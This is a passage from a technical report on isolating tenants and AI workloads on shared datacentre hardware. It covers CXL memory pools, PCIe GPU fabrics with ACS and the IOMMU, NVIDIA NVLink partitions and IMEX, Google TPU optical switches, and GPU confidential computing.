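The 3.3% overhead is encouraging, but it comes from a simplified processor model that waits for each memory access to finish before it continues. Real server processors overlap many accesses, so their overhead could be higher or lower. The researchers expect a 4 KiB cache to be enough for a search through the terabyte in their storage example, but the memory they simulated was 64 times smaller.

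### Limits for AI workloads

Space-Control protects a trusted process from everything else on its host. The researchers acknowledge that if the process itself is compromised while running, its data loses both confidentiality and integrity. A program that serves a language model and keeps its users' conversations in shared memory would be a trusted process, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would gain all of its permissions.

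The design does better at containing the AI workload itself, which an operator may also want to do. A hostile process can access only the memory ranges in its table entries, even if it takes over the host's operating system. But the process can propose new entries for itself, so containment also depends on how carefully the fabric manager approves them.

The design does not guarantee protection against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. The side-channel exclusion is made more important by the fact that data from a forbidden load can reach the host's chip before the checker rejects the load, and a hostile program might be able to detect traces of the data's arrival.

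Accelerators are a bigger problem because they move data by DMA, and the checker covers only loads and stores by the host's processor. The researchers respond that Linux keeps the shared region separate from ordinary memory, so devices cannot reach it by DMA unless someone sets up a direct mapping. But operators running AI workloads are likely to want a direct mapping. Accelerators can read and write fabric memory without going through the host, as Das Sharma and Wagh describe in *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1*, so the host's checker does not check those requests.

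The memory device can still check these requests. According to the CXL Consortium, an accelerator that uses this direct path must connect to its own edge port, so its requests carry their own source number. But that number identifies the whole accelerator, so if two tenants' jobs share one GPU, the fabric cannot distinguish their requests. This is the same gap that Space-Control closes on the host.

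An operator could forbid the direct path and have the processor copy data from shared memory into local memory for the GPU to read. This would be slower, and because Space-Control encrypts the process's local pages, a GPU reading them by DMA would presumably receive scrambled data. The process would have to put an unencrypted copy in an unprotected buffer, where the operating system could read it too.

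It is also uncertain how much AI workloads would slow down, because the measurements come from graph programs. A model that read its cached results in long stretches might slow down about as much as PageRank, while scattered reads would slow it down more.

### Permissions that travel with the request

Stark and colleagues suggest moving the access decision to the memory device and giving programs tokens that prove what they may use. They base these on macaroons, a kind of token designed for the web. The issuer writes down a permission, for example to use a certain gigabyte of memory, and computes a signature from it with a secret key. The holder can add a restriction, such as "only the first 4 KB" or "only until 5 p.m.", by computing a new signature from the restriction and the current signature, then discarding the current one. If the holder passes the token on, the recipient cannot remove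 the restriction, because that would require the discarded signature. The device has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation to check whether the token is genuine.

A token could cover a few kilobytes instead of 64 MB, and one program could share memory with another without going through the fabric manager. The device would check requests from accelerators the same way it checks requests from processors. It would revoke a group of tokens by deleting their key.

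When Stark and colleagues wrote, nobody had built such tokens into low-level hardware, and repeating the calculation for every access would add to a delay that is already several hundred nanoseconds. Tokens are also weaker than Space-Control against a hostile operating system, which could copy a token from a program's memory and use it unless a restriction ties the token to one user.

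## GPUs assigned to servers over a PCIe fabric

Operators can pool GPUs without CXL. In a composable system, the GPUs sit in a separate chassis, and PCIe switches attach each one to whichever server needs it. The server then uses the GPU as if it were plugged into its own motherboard. Unlike Pond and Space-Control, composable systems are commercial products. Cisco offers one with Liqid in which a single server can have up to 30 GPUs, or 20 servers can share them (Cisco, 2026).

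### From the chassis to the server

Liqid's 2021 white paper, *Composability over PCIe Explained*, describes a system in which cables run from an adapter card in each server to a PCIe switch, and from the switch to the chassis. A management computer, the Liqid Director, has its own PCIe link to the switch and another to the chassis.

To attach a GPU, a user logs in to the Director's web page, which lists only the servers and GPUs assigned to that user's group. The user picks a server and a GPU and clicks "Reprogram". The Director configures the chassis, switch and adapter, which takes 15 to 20 seconds, and the GPU appears on the server's PCIe bus. The server needs the GPU's ordinary driver but no Liqid software. Liqid says the switch adds about 100 nanoseconds of delay.

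Standard PCIe has no way to assign GPUs on a shared fabric to different servers. It is a tree with one host at the root. The host searches the tree to find every device, a step called enumeration, and gives each device a range of addresses. Two hosts on the same tree would each try to claim every device.

Haché, an engineer at the chip maker Microchip, explains that firmware in his company's switches avoids the conflict by intercepting each host's enumeration and presenting a virtual switch that contains only the devices bound to that host. When the host later uses one of its GPUs, the switch translates between the host's addresses and the fabric's. According to slides from the Flash Memory Summit (2018), a small processor in the switch handles only the configuration, while the switch hardware routes the data.

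In Haché's demonstration, a Windows host trained an image classifier on four GPUs. The fabric manager could then unbind two of them, and the switch simulated their physical removal. This freed the two GPUs for other work, such as jobs on a Linux host attached to the same fabric.

### What the binding and the IOMMU stop

Suppose hosts A and B each have a GPU in the same chassis. Host A does not find B's GPU when it enumerates its devices, and none of A's addresses lead to it. An attacker with full control of A's operating system therefore cannot send commands to B's GPU.

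This guarantee depends on the switch firmware, the Director and everyone who can log in to the Director as an administrator. The Director's web page and programming interface are on the customer's Ethernet network, so an attacker with a stolen administrator's password could rebind GPUs without defeating any PCIe protection. Liqid also lets SLURM, a common job scheduler, control the bindings, so a workload with permission to submit jobs may be able to trigger a change. Workloads on the research cloud Chameleon can't do this. According to Chameleon's *Composable Hardware*, users file a ticket and staff recompose the fabric because the task is complex, not for security reasons.

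Liqid splits large installations into pods because PCIe limits the number of devices on one bus to 255. A server cannot receive a GPU from another pod, so a mistaken assignment can only connect a GPU to a server in its own pod.

Binding a GPU to a server does not restrict the GPU's access to that server's memory, so the IOMMU has to protect it. If one tenant rents the whole server, disabling the IOMMU exposes mainly that tenant's own memory. If the server runs virtual machines for several tenants, disabling the IOMMU could let a tenant with direct control of a GPU read the memory of the other virtual machines and the hypervisor.

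### Direct traffic between devices

The IOMMU is in the host processor, at the root of the tree. Two devices under the same switch can exchange data without going through the root, and the IOMMU cannot check this peer-to-peer traffic when it bypasses the root. Peer-to-peer traffic matters a great deal for AI because GPUs working on one model exchange data constantly. Liqid claims that it raises the bandwidth between devices by nearly 300%, and Microchip's switches allow it by default.

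*PCI Express Access Control Services (ACS)* (2005), from PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCIe, defines seven controls, most of them in switch ports. All are off until software turns them on. The most important for isolation is request redirect, which forces peer-to-peer requests up to the root complex. The root complex connects the host to PCIe, and it either sends the requests back down to their target or blocks them. Egress control, which is optional for manufacturers, lets the switch itself block requests between chosen ports. Source validation checks that a request carries a bus number from below the port where it arrived, so that a device cannot pose as one elsewhere in the tree.

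Redirecting the traffic slows it considerably. In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, Yan measured transfers between an NVIDIA H100 GPU and a network card under the same switch. On a server without virtual machines, they ran at about 85 gigabits a second with ACS on and 390 with it off. A second set of results reached only 120 with ACS off, so the gain from turning it off seems to vary between machines.

Some operators turn ACS off. Hedgehog's glossary entry *PCIe Access Control Services (ACS)* calls this typical of AI clusters, though a vendor's glossary is weak evidence. Huawei's *[P2P Bandwidth] Low Cross-Ring PIX Bandwidth Due to ACS Triggered by IOMMU* lists ACS as a possible cause of slow transfers between its accelerators. Turning ACS off is reasonable if all the devices under a switch belong to one tenant, but if they belong to different tenants' virtual machines, one tenant's GPU could read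 or overwrite the memory of another tenant's GPU, even with the IOMMU on.

Yan also found a way to recover the speed inside a virtual machine with ACS on. The GPU stores address translations, as CXL.cache devices do, and marks its later requests as already translated. Another ACS control, direct translated peer-to-peer, lets the switch send these requests straight to their target. Transfer speed in the virtual machine rose from 85 to 390 gigabits a second.

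The drawback is that the device itself marks the request. PCI-SIG requires the switch to pass a marked request directly, regardless of the settings for redirect and egress control. An attacker who altered the GPU's firmware could mark a request for an address that the IOMMU never approved. The GPU's firmware is therefore part of the trusted computing base of every tenant under the switch. An operator who does not trust a device that far can use an ACS control that rejects all marked requests, but this also rules out the faster route.

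ACS governs only PCIe. Many large NVIDIA systems carry traffic between GPUs over separate NVLink connections, which need controls of their own.

### Whether the software knows which devices are separate

Linux puts devices that can reach each other without a check into one IOMMU group, and the whole group has to go to the same virtual machine. An operator who has turned ACS off should therefore find that Linux does not let them divide the GPUs under a switch among tenants.

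Gunthorpe (2025) reported in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* that Linux put every device under a switch in its own IOMMU group even when ACS was off on the switch's ports. Gunthorpe, an NVIDIA engineer, called this "a serious failure" of the security model for assigning devices to virtual machines. An operator could therefore have given two tenants a GPU each that Linux reported as isolated, even though each GPU could reach the other's memory. The proposed patches correct the groups, but Gunthorpe warns that people who turned ACS off may have to turn it back on, at least for some devices.

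Wrongly merging IOMMU groups does less harm than wrongly separating them. *Revert "PCI: Enable ACS after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms"* (Sadhasivam, 2026) withdrew a change that had caused older Linux versions to merge groups that should have been separate. According to a bug report from April 2026, this made the virtualization software on one machine refuse to start a virtual machine. The user lost a service, but no tenant gained access to another's device.

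The hardware can also be at fault. In July 2026, Helgaas accepted a workaround for a switch whose request redirect does not work (Helgaas, 2026, *PCI: Add ACS quirk for Pericom PI7C9X2G608 switches*). The switch is small, uses an old PCIe generation and is unlikely to connect modern GPUs, but it shows that a check can fail even when its setting is enabled.

Composable systems make all this harder to verify. A host's operating system configures the switch it finds, which on Microchip's fabric is virtual. Neither Liqid nor Haché explains how ACS settings on the host affect the physical switches, so an operator would need to ask the vendor or test the route. Gunthorpe (2026) points out in *PCI: Disable ACS SV capability for the broken IDT switches* that Linux sets ACS at boot and does not change it while running. The GPUs on a composable server, however, can be reassigned at any time.

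Traffic between GPUs bound to different hosts should be less of a concern, because a GPU bound to host A uses A's addresses, and none of these lead to host B's devices. But vendors also sell features that open paths between hosts. Chameleon reports that its GigaIO system, a competitor to Liqid's, has a test mode in which servers can reach each other's memory by DMA. An operator who enables that mode needs another check to keep the hosts separate, because the binding no longer does.

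### Preparing a GPU for the next tenant

Unbinding a GPU removes the old host's route to it but does not necessarily change anything on the GPU. The last tenant may have left data in memory, settings in registers, stored address translations and altered firmware.

Device memory is the most obvious risk, since it can hold a model's weights and its users' conversations. A reset stops any unfinished work and returns registers to their starting values, but whether it also erases the memory depends on the GPU. An NVIDIA A100 can overwrite its own memory at more than a terabyte a second, so clearing 80 GB adds less than a tenth of a second to the 15 to 20 seconds that Liqid needs to attach the GPU.

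Stored translations are a risk if the device fails to drop them when Linux tells it to. Chen (2026), in *iommu/arm-smmu-v3: Quarantine device upon ATC invalidation timeout*, warns that on Arm processors such a device may keep writing to memory that now has another use and silently corrupt the data there. Chen's patches would quarantine the device. Linux's handling of device resets has also needed repairs, which were part of *IOMMU Fixes for Linux v7.1-rc3* (Roedel, 2026). Submitted in May, this was probably the largest set of IOMMU fixes so far.

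Firmware is harder to check because it survives a reset and a loss of power. A tenant who rents a whole server controls its operating system and can try to load altered firmware onto the GPU. A GPU that accepts only firmware signed by its maker blocks most such attempts, although an old signed version with a known flaw might still load. The next host cannot rely on the version number the GPU reports, because altered firmware could report a false one. Device attestation is meant to solve this problem.

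As with pooled memory, the operator should finish cleaning a GPU before the new tenant gets access. A composable fabric makes this convenient because the operator can bind each returned GPU to a maintenance server, reset it, overwrite its memory and check its firmware before putting it back in the pool.

Liqid's white paper describes the process from requesting a GPU to first using it on a server, and Chameleon's instructions explain how to reserve servers and combine their GPUs, but neither covers what happens to a GPU's contents afterwards. Liqid and Chameleon may well clear GPUs without documenting it. A tenant with confidential data should still ask whether they do, and can overwrite the GPU's memory before giving it back.

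### Pooling devices in software

*My CXL Pool Obviates Your PCIe Switch* (Zhong, Berger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that equipping a rack with PCIe switches, including adapters, cables and software, easily costs $80,000. It proposes that operators instead share devices through a CXL memory pool, which costs about $600 per host and which they may already have for other reasons.

Their main targets are drives and network cards. On average, 54% of drive capacity and 29% of network bandwidth in Azure are stranded. If servers' needs are independent, the stranded share falls with the square root of the number of servers in the pool. In a pool of eight servers, about 19% of drive capacity (54% ÷ √8) and about 10% of network bandwidth (29% ÷ √8) would be stranded.

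Each device stays plugged into one server. Suppose a program on host B wants to send data through a network card in host A:

1. The program puts the data in a buffer in CXL memory that both hosts can use.
2. Software on host B writes a short message to host A, also in shared memory.
3. Software on host A reads the message and instructs the card to start.
4. The card fetches the data from the shared buffer by DMA.

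The software also has to keep the hosts' caches consistent, because current CXL pools do not.

Zhong and colleagues built prototypes of the main parts. They placed a network card's buffers in a real CXL pool, with the card attached to one processor of a two-processor server and the program running on the other. The extra distance had a negligible effect on network delay and did not reduce the maximum throughput. In a separate test, a message from one host to another took about 600 nanoseconds. This includes step 2 and reading the message in step 3, but not the rest of the device operation. They did not test GPUs, and they expect the design to suit general-purpose computing better than machine learning, which needs more bandwidth.

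The design also moves part of the boundary between tenants into host software. In Liqid's system, the switch gives host B no route to host A's devices. In this design, host B can always send a request, and software on host A must allow or block it. The orchestrator, which assigns devices to hosts, runs in a container on one of the hosts, and an agent on each host configures that host's devices.

An attacker who took over host A could therefore read or change everything that other hosts send through its network card, unless they encrypt it. An attacker who took over the orchestrator's host could reassign devices across the whole pool. Even a host with no devices of its own might read other hosts' buffers or forge messages if it has access to the same shared region on the memory device. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse these risks. Host software could apply finer rules than a switch, for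 example by allowing a tenant to use a drive but not to change its settings. These rules would protect other tenants only as long as the host remains secure.

They suggest moving the orchestrator and the agents onto smart network cards. A tenant who broke into a host's operating system would then not automatically control how devices are assigned. However, the data would still pass through memory that several hosts can open.

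## Large accelerator systems divided among tenants: NVIDIA's NVLink racks and Google's TPU pods

The largest AI systems connect their accelerators with dedicated links instead of PCIe. NVIDIA connects up to 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink, and Google connects thousands of TPUs through its own interconnect. Operators can divide either system among tenants. NVIDIA's switches carry packets, and settings determine which GPUs can exchange them. Google's switches are arrays of mirrors, and two tenants' chips are isolated because no mirror sends light between them.

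### How one GPU reads another's memory

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with two processors and four GPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so it counts as a host. A program spread over several of these hosts can treat their GPUs as one large accelerator with shared memory. Suppose the part of the program on host 2 needs results from a GPU on host 1. NVIDIA describes the steps:

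1. The program on host 1 allocates GPU memory and obtains a handle, a token that stands for that memory. The GPU driver maps the memory to a fabric address, which other hosts' GPUs can use.
2. The program sends the handle to its counterpart on host 2 in an ordinary message.
3. The driver on host 2 obtains the mapping from host 1 and links an address in the local program to the same fabric address.
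4. When the GPU on host 2 reads the local address, it recognises that the memory belongs to another GPU and sends NVLink packets to fetch the data.

The third step needs a privileged service that can communicate between hosts, because the two hosts run separate operating systems. NVIDIA calls this service IMEX, for internode memory exchange. It runs on every participating host and sends its messages over the hosts' ordinary network. Once it has arranged the sharing, it is not involved in the reads and writes.

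### Partitions

A GB200 NVL72 rack starts as a single partition in which all 72 GPUs can communicate, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. An administrator can replace this default partition with smaller ones, down to one GPU each. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, and a partition cannot extend beyond the set of GPUs that NVLink connects.

The fabric manager runs on one of the switch trays. When an administrator creates a partition, the fabric manager sets the routes and fabric addresses on the GPUs so that their memory traffic stays inside the partition (NVIDIA, 2025). Each NVLink connection belongs to one partition. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switches, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them. However, the cables remain in place, and all the partitions in a rack share the same switches.

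Some of the settings that enforce the boundary are on the tenants' GPUs. A tenant who rents whole trays may control the operating system and the GPU driver, so the boundary holds only if neither can rewrite the routes. The GPU's firmware is then part of the trusted computing base, unless the switches independently drop packets addressed to another partition. An operator with potentially hostile tenants should ask NVIDIA whether the switches do this.

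An administrator can define a partition by the GPUs' built-in identifiers or by their locations in the rack. If a technician moves a tray, GPUs assigned by identifier stay in their partition. A partition defined by location includes whatever GPUs are in its slots, so a replacement tray joins the tenant's partition automatically. This makes repairs easier, but a tray placed in the wrong slot could give one tenant another tenant's GPUs. A new tray is safer in a rack partitioned by identifier, because its GPUs can't communicate over NVLink until someone assigns them to a partition. This is true only if the default partition has stopped taking in new GPUs, which happens once an administrator creates or changes a partition.

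### A rack split between two tenants

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example of splitting a 72-GPU rack evenly. The administrator logs in to the lead switch tray, deletes the default partition and creates two empty ones. The administrator then adds the 36 GPUs in compute trays 1 to 9 to the first partition and the 36 in trays 10 to 18 to the second, and resets all the GPUs or reboots the trays. If tenant A rents the first half and tenant B the second, the split affects transfers as follows.

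| Transfer | Do the NVLink switches permit it? | What else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Between A's GPUs on one host | Yes | The host's operating system and GPU driver |
| Between A's GPUs on different hosts | Yes | IMEX and the drivers on both hosts |
| Between A's GPUs and B's GPUs | No | Nothing on NVLink |
| Between A's hosts and B's hosts over Ethernet or InfiniBand | The switches don't carry it | That network's own controls |
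| Between either tenant and common storage | The switches don't carry it | The storage system's permissions |

NVIDIA warns about the last two rows, saying that partitioning is one part of isolation and does not isolate other networks or storage. A tenant's model could be completely separate from its neighbour on NVLink and still reach the neighbour's hosts through an open port on the datacentre network.

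The split in the example follows the boundaries between trays, but NVIDIA also allows an administrator to put GPUs from one tray in different partitions. Tenants who shared a tray would also share its PCIe connections and possibly its operating system. The IOMMU and a hypervisor would then have to keep them apart, as on any shared server.

Tenants control their own hosts but cannot change the split, because the fabric manager runs on the switch tray. An administrator can change it from the switch's command line, and other software can send requests to the controller's programming interface. NVIDIA's example requests travel over an unencrypted connection inside the switch and include a client's name but no password, so anyone with a login on the lead switch can probably move GPUs between tenants. An operator who opens this interface to other machines needs to require credentials and restrict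 who can connect.

Tenants may also be able to change partitions indirectly. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes NICo, NVIDIA's software for provisioning servers, which lets tenants manage logical partitions without knowing how the rack is wired. A tenant can use it to move its GPUs between logical partitions. An AI agent with the tenant's NICo credentials could therefore change which GPUs exchange data over NVLink, though presumably only among GPUs the tenant already rents.

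Two tenants in separate partitions of a rack still share its nine switch trays, controller and power supply. A compute tray failure affects only its own partition, but in a single-rack system a switch failure cuts the NVLink connection of every GPU in every partition. Partitioning protects each tenant's data from the other, but it does not protect either tenant from faults in the shared hardware. The timing of traffic through that hardware can also leak information.

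The switches can copy a message to several GPUs at once, a feature called multicast. The rack supports only 1,024 multicast groups, which the administrator has to divide. The default partition holds all of them. In the even split, each tenant gets 512, so neither can use up the other's share.

### Separating users inside a partition

Splitting the rack may be unnecessary, because NVIDIA says the isolation from the job scheduler and IMEX is often sufficient. An unsplit rack keeps all 72 GPUs in one partition and relies on software to decide which hosts can share memory.

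Each copy of IMEX has a list of the hosts it may work with. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* gives three scopes for the list: every host on the same NVLink system, the hosts in one partition, or the hosts running one job. For a per-job list, SLURM can run a script that writes the job's hosts into the list and starts IMEX before the job begins, and another that stops IMEX when the job ends.

NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends the per-job arrangement because it prevents a user from reading the memory of another user's job on a different host. The arrangement works best when each host runs one job at a time. AWS warns that restarting IMEX disrupts other jobs on the same hosts, so its version of the script requires that jobs not share hosts.

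IMEX channels can separate users who share hosts. A channel is a device file in the host's operating system, and file permissions determine which users can open it. For all of a user's memory sharing, the GPU driver uses the lowest-numbered channel that the user can open. In an example from NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels*, two users each have a private channel but can also open channel 0, so the driver assigns both to channel 0 and they are no longer isolated from each other.

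The remedy is to give each user access to exactly one channel, with the same number on every host where that user runs jobs. NVIDIA notes that a SLURM plugin can manage the channels, which is useful because they disappear when a host reboots. An unnecessary permission is more dangerous than a missing one, because a program fails with an error if its user has no channel, but two users who share a channel by mistake may notice nothing wrong.

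IMEX and its channels depend on the hosts' operating systems. An attacker who took over one host could open any channel there and try to import memory that jobs on other hosts had exported. NVIDIA's advice that IMEX is often sufficient seems reasonable for colleagues running jobs on machines their company manages. Customers who control their own hosts need separate partitions, because they could change the permissions meant to contain them.

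IMEX also affects how an operator can cut off a misbehaving workload. If the operator shuts the service down normally on one host, it notifies the other hosts, and they lose access to the memory that host exported (NVIDIA's *Signal handling*). If the hosts instead lose their network connection, IMEX by default does not clean up until the connection returns (NVIDIA's *Connections, Quorum, and Clean up*), though the operator can set a time limit (NVIDIA's *IMEX Service Config Options*).

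The data itself travels over NVLink, so disconnecting a host from the ordinary network may not cut off its GPUs' access to memory on other hosts. Removing the GPUs from the partition or switching off the tray would be more reliable.

### When the split changes or the fabric manager fails

NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs, and advises operators to pause them and schedule a maintenance window. The commands also return before the change is complete. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation*, the response means only that the system has accepted the request, and includes a number for checking its progress. An operator who took this response to mean the change was complete could give a tenant a GPU that was still in the previous partition.

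A GPU should also be reset when it joins a partition. NVIDIA says the reset clears the GPU's registers, memory and old routing information, and that the GPU is usually back within a few seconds. In the 36/36 example, GPUs keep reporting the wrong partition number until the administrator resets them. The reset is only a recommendation, so the operator has to make sure it happens.

The example runs the reset from the host's operating system, which a hostile tenant may control. An operator taking GPUs back from such a tenant would do better to power-cycle the tray from outside. In the meantime, the operator could keep the GPUs in the partition that NVIDIA's maintenance procedure reserves for hardware that is out for repair.

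If the fabric manager crashes, existing partitions keep working and jobs continue. The fabric manager restarts automatically and restores the partitions from a saved record. If the crash interrupts a request to add GPUs, it undoes the partial change. If the crash interrupts a removal, it finishes the removal. Both rules leave fewer GPUs able to communicate, which is safer for isolation.

A reboot of the switch tray that runs the fabric manager is more serious, because jobs using NVLink abort and their GPUs need a reset. As of NVIDIA's July 2025 guide, the saved record was stored only on that tray, so a fabric manager started on a different tray could not use it to rebuild the partitions.

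Two settings determine whether a restart can undo the tenants' separation. One controls whether the fabric manager restores the saved partitions or erases them, and the other controls whether it creates a default partition. If the operator chooses to erase the partitions while the default partition is enabled, the fabric manager replaces A's and B's partitions with one that contains all 72 GPUs. The factory setting is to restore the partitions, but an administrator might change that setting to fix an unrelated fault.

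Turning the default partition off is safer for a rack with several tenants. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, the fabric manager then disables routing until someone creates a partition. If the record were lost, the tenants' jobs would stop, but one tenant's GPUs would not be connected to another's.

If the fabric manager in a two-rack system detects an incorrectly connected cable between the racks' switches, it marks every partition as unhealthy and rejects requests to create partitions or to add or remove GPUs. Until a technician fixes the cable, the operator cannot use partitions to cut off a tenant.

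### Dividing one GPU

The smallest NVLink partition is a whole GPU, which is more than many small models need. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, divides one GPU into hardware instances. Each instance has its own compute units, portion of memory, and share of the cache and memory controllers. A program in one instance can't address another instance's memory or slow that instance down by filling its cache. The instances still share the GPU's PCIe connection, power and cooling.

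Each instance size is named for its number of compute slices and amount of memory. For a B300 GPU, NVIDIA lists sizes from 1g.35gb, which has one of the GPU's seven compute slices and about 35 GB of memory, to 7g.278gb, which uses the whole GPU. The smallest size is for testing and running small models, while the larger ones can handle some training. A rack of 72 such GPUs could in principle provide 504 of the smallest instances.

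NVLink partitions can't separate tenants who share a GPU, because the whole GPU belongs to one partition. Those tenants depend for isolation on MIG and on the host software that creates and assigns its instances. A model too large for one GPU needs several GPUs in the same partition, and MIG doesn't help with that.

### Google's optical circuits

Google divides its TPU systems into much larger units. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine with 4,096 chips in 64 blocks. Each block fills one rack and contains 64 chips, arranged in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and 16 ordinary servers that each control four chips. Fixed electrical cables connect the chips within a block, and optical fibres connect the blocks.

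Each block has 16 optical links on each of its six faces, or 96 in all. Links in matching positions on opposite faces go to the same optical switch, so each block connects to 96 ÷ 2 = 48 switches. Each switch has two connections from each of the machine's 64 blocks, or 128 in all, plus eight spare ports for testing and repairs.

Inside the switch, tiny mirrors reflect light from one fibre into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move. The switch doesn't read packets or look up addresses, and it can connect each fibre to only one other fibre at a time.

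A tenant's set of chips is called a slice. Suppose a tenant requests 192 chips, or three blocks in a row. The scheduler can pick any three available blocks, even if they are far apart in the datacentre. Sixteen of the switches then connect the first block to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. The other 32 connect each block's remaining faces to each other, so that the chips form closed loops in all three dimensions. These loops double the bandwidth across the middle of the slice.

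If a second tenant has another three blocks, the fibres from those blocks lead to the same 48 switches, but no mirror connects them to the first tenant's blocks. A chip in one slice can't send a packet to the other slice over this interconnect, whatever address it uses. The connections stay fixed for the whole training job.

Google has kept the design in larger systems. Its TPU v5p pods have up to 8,960 chips, and pods of Ironwood, the seventh generation, have up to 9,216. Both use optical switches to join blocks of 64 chips. Trillium, the generation between them, connects at most 256 chips in a two-dimensional layout, so Google's claims about TPU v4 do not necessarily apply to it.

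### What Google claims about security

Jouppi and colleagues claim that optical switching "enables an air gapped network isolation between different slices", which improves security when several customers share the machine. They base this claim on the design and do not report trying to break the isolation.

"Air gapped" normally describes a computer with no physical connection to other networks. In a TPU v4 system, the fibres are already in place, and software can connect two slices by moving mirrors. The slices therefore stay isolated only while that software works correctly and no attacker controls it.

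The claim also can't apply to slices smaller than a block. In Google's sample of slices from one day in November 2022, 29% had fewer than 64 chips. Two such slices can be in the same rack, where fixed electrical cables join the chips and no optical switch can disconnect them. Each TPU has a built-in router, so Google presumably keeps these slices apart with routing settings, much as NVIDIA does. About 2.5% of the slices had only one or two chips, fewer than the four that a single server controls. If Google gave the server's remaining chips to another customer, isolation between the two customers would also depend on that server's software.

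The claim also doesn't cover the ordinary datacentre network. The servers that control the TPUs need this network to load data and save results, and a model can use machines outside the TPU system while it runs. In one test, Jouppi and colleagues kept part of a recommendation model on 64 external servers. Google's Multislice feature lets one training job use several slices by sending data between them over the datacentre network. Two slices with no optical connection may therefore still be able to reach each other through their servers, unless controls on that network prevent it.

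### Permission tables and missing circuits compared

NVIDIA's approach allows much finer division than Google's. An operator can give a tenant one GPU, or use MIG to give it part of one. Google's optical switches can separate only whole blocks, so a tenant who needs 100 TPU v4 chips has to take 128 to be separated from other tenants this way.

TPU pods have the advantage for large jobs. A TPU v4 slice with 1,024 chips has 16 blocks, and all the traffic between its chips can stay on the isolated interconnect. About 12% of the slices in Google's sample were at least this large. The same number of GPUs would need at least 15 NVL72 racks. Partitions can't extend across racks, so the job must send some traffic over a network such as InfiniBand, which NVLink partitioning doesn't protect. The tenant of a large GPU cluster therefore depends on both NVLink partitioning and the network's isolation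 for the model's own computation, and the network's isolation may be weaker.

Optical switches move their mirrors in milliseconds, while a GPU reset takes seconds but also clears the GPU's memory. Moving the mirrors doesn't clear the TPU's memory. A TPU v4 has 32 GiB of memory and can transfer 1,200 GB a second, so overwriting all of it would take at least about 29 milliseconds. Preparing the chips for a new tenant therefore probably takes longer than moving the mirrors. These delays matter little for jobs that run for days.

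Mistakes should be easier to notice with optical switches. If a wrong setting lets one of A's GPUs send packets to B, A's own traffic can continue, so the mistake may go unnoticed. But an optical switch must disconnect a fibre in A's slice from its proper partner before connecting it to B's slice. This breaks a loop in A's slice, and probably one in B's, and is likely to disrupt both jobs. An attacker who controlled the switches could still make the change between jobs, when no one would notice a missing link.

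A workload also has less opportunity to attack an optical switch than an NVLink switch. An NVLink switch processes the packets that tenants send, so any tenant could exploit a flaw in how it handles them. An optical switch's mirrors reflect whatever light arrives, and nothing in a tenant's data can move them, so an attacker would have to take over the software that controls the switch. However, the mirrors provide no protection once two blocks are connected, because they can't tell a permitted packet from a forbidden one.

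Failures of shared hardware affect several tenants in both systems. One failed switch disconnects every GPU in an NVL72 rack from NVLink. Each optical switch in a TPU pod serves all 64 blocks, but losing one removes only one of the 48 pairs of links from each block. The effect on a job depends on whether its chips can route around the missing links. Servers fail more often than switches, and the optical switches let the scheduler replace a faulty block with a healthy one from anywhere in the machine. In an NVL72 rack, a job that loses a tray can continue on the remaining GPUs or wait for a repair, but it can't bring in a GPU from another rack over NVLink.

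Both approaches depend on a controller to about the same degree. Someone who takes over NVIDIA's fabric manager can put two tenants' GPUs in one partition, and someone who takes over the software that controls Google's mirrors can connect two tenants' blocks. For a tenant who fills whole blocks for weeks, having no circuit to other tenants' blocks is probably the stronger protection, because a neighbour has fewer components to attack. It offers little protection to a tenant with eight chips, whose neighbours are in the same rack and connected by the same cables.

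## Encrypting and attesting a workload: confidential computing on GPUs and CXL memory

NVLink partitions and optical circuits separate tenants from each other, but not from the operator, who controls the hypervisors and fabric managers. Confidential computing aims to protect a workload's data from the operator too. The hardware encrypts the data, or blocks access to it, while a program is using it. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it is running. The tenant can use this to check a machine before sending it anything secret.

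Early confidential computing systems protected only the CPU and its main memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, as more AI computation and data moved onto them.

### One confidential job

Suppose a hospital rents a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU to run a language model on patient records. It doesn't want the operator's software or staff to read the records or copy the model's weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the components of such a system. The job would go roughly as follows:

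1. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and detect tampering.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode.
3. The processor signs a measurement (a kind of fingerprint) of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU signs a report of its own. The hospital checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the software is what it expected.
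4. If the checks succeed, the GPU releases the keys for an encrypted session with the virtual machine. The hospital sends the virtual machine the key to the model's encrypted weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory by DMA, so the GPU driver encrypts a copy of the data and puts it in a buffer outside that memory. The GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted.

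Accounts differ on whether data stays encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the GPU blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Yin and Wang are more likely to be right, because they rely on a detailed reconstruction of NVIDIA's design, while Asad and Grunseid studied only performance. The difference would matter to an attacker who could tap the memory chips, but these are inside the GPU's package and hard to reach.

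### Locking the device

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a PCI-SIG standard, could make the buffers unnecessary. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell lists direct access through TDISP as an alternative to the buffers.

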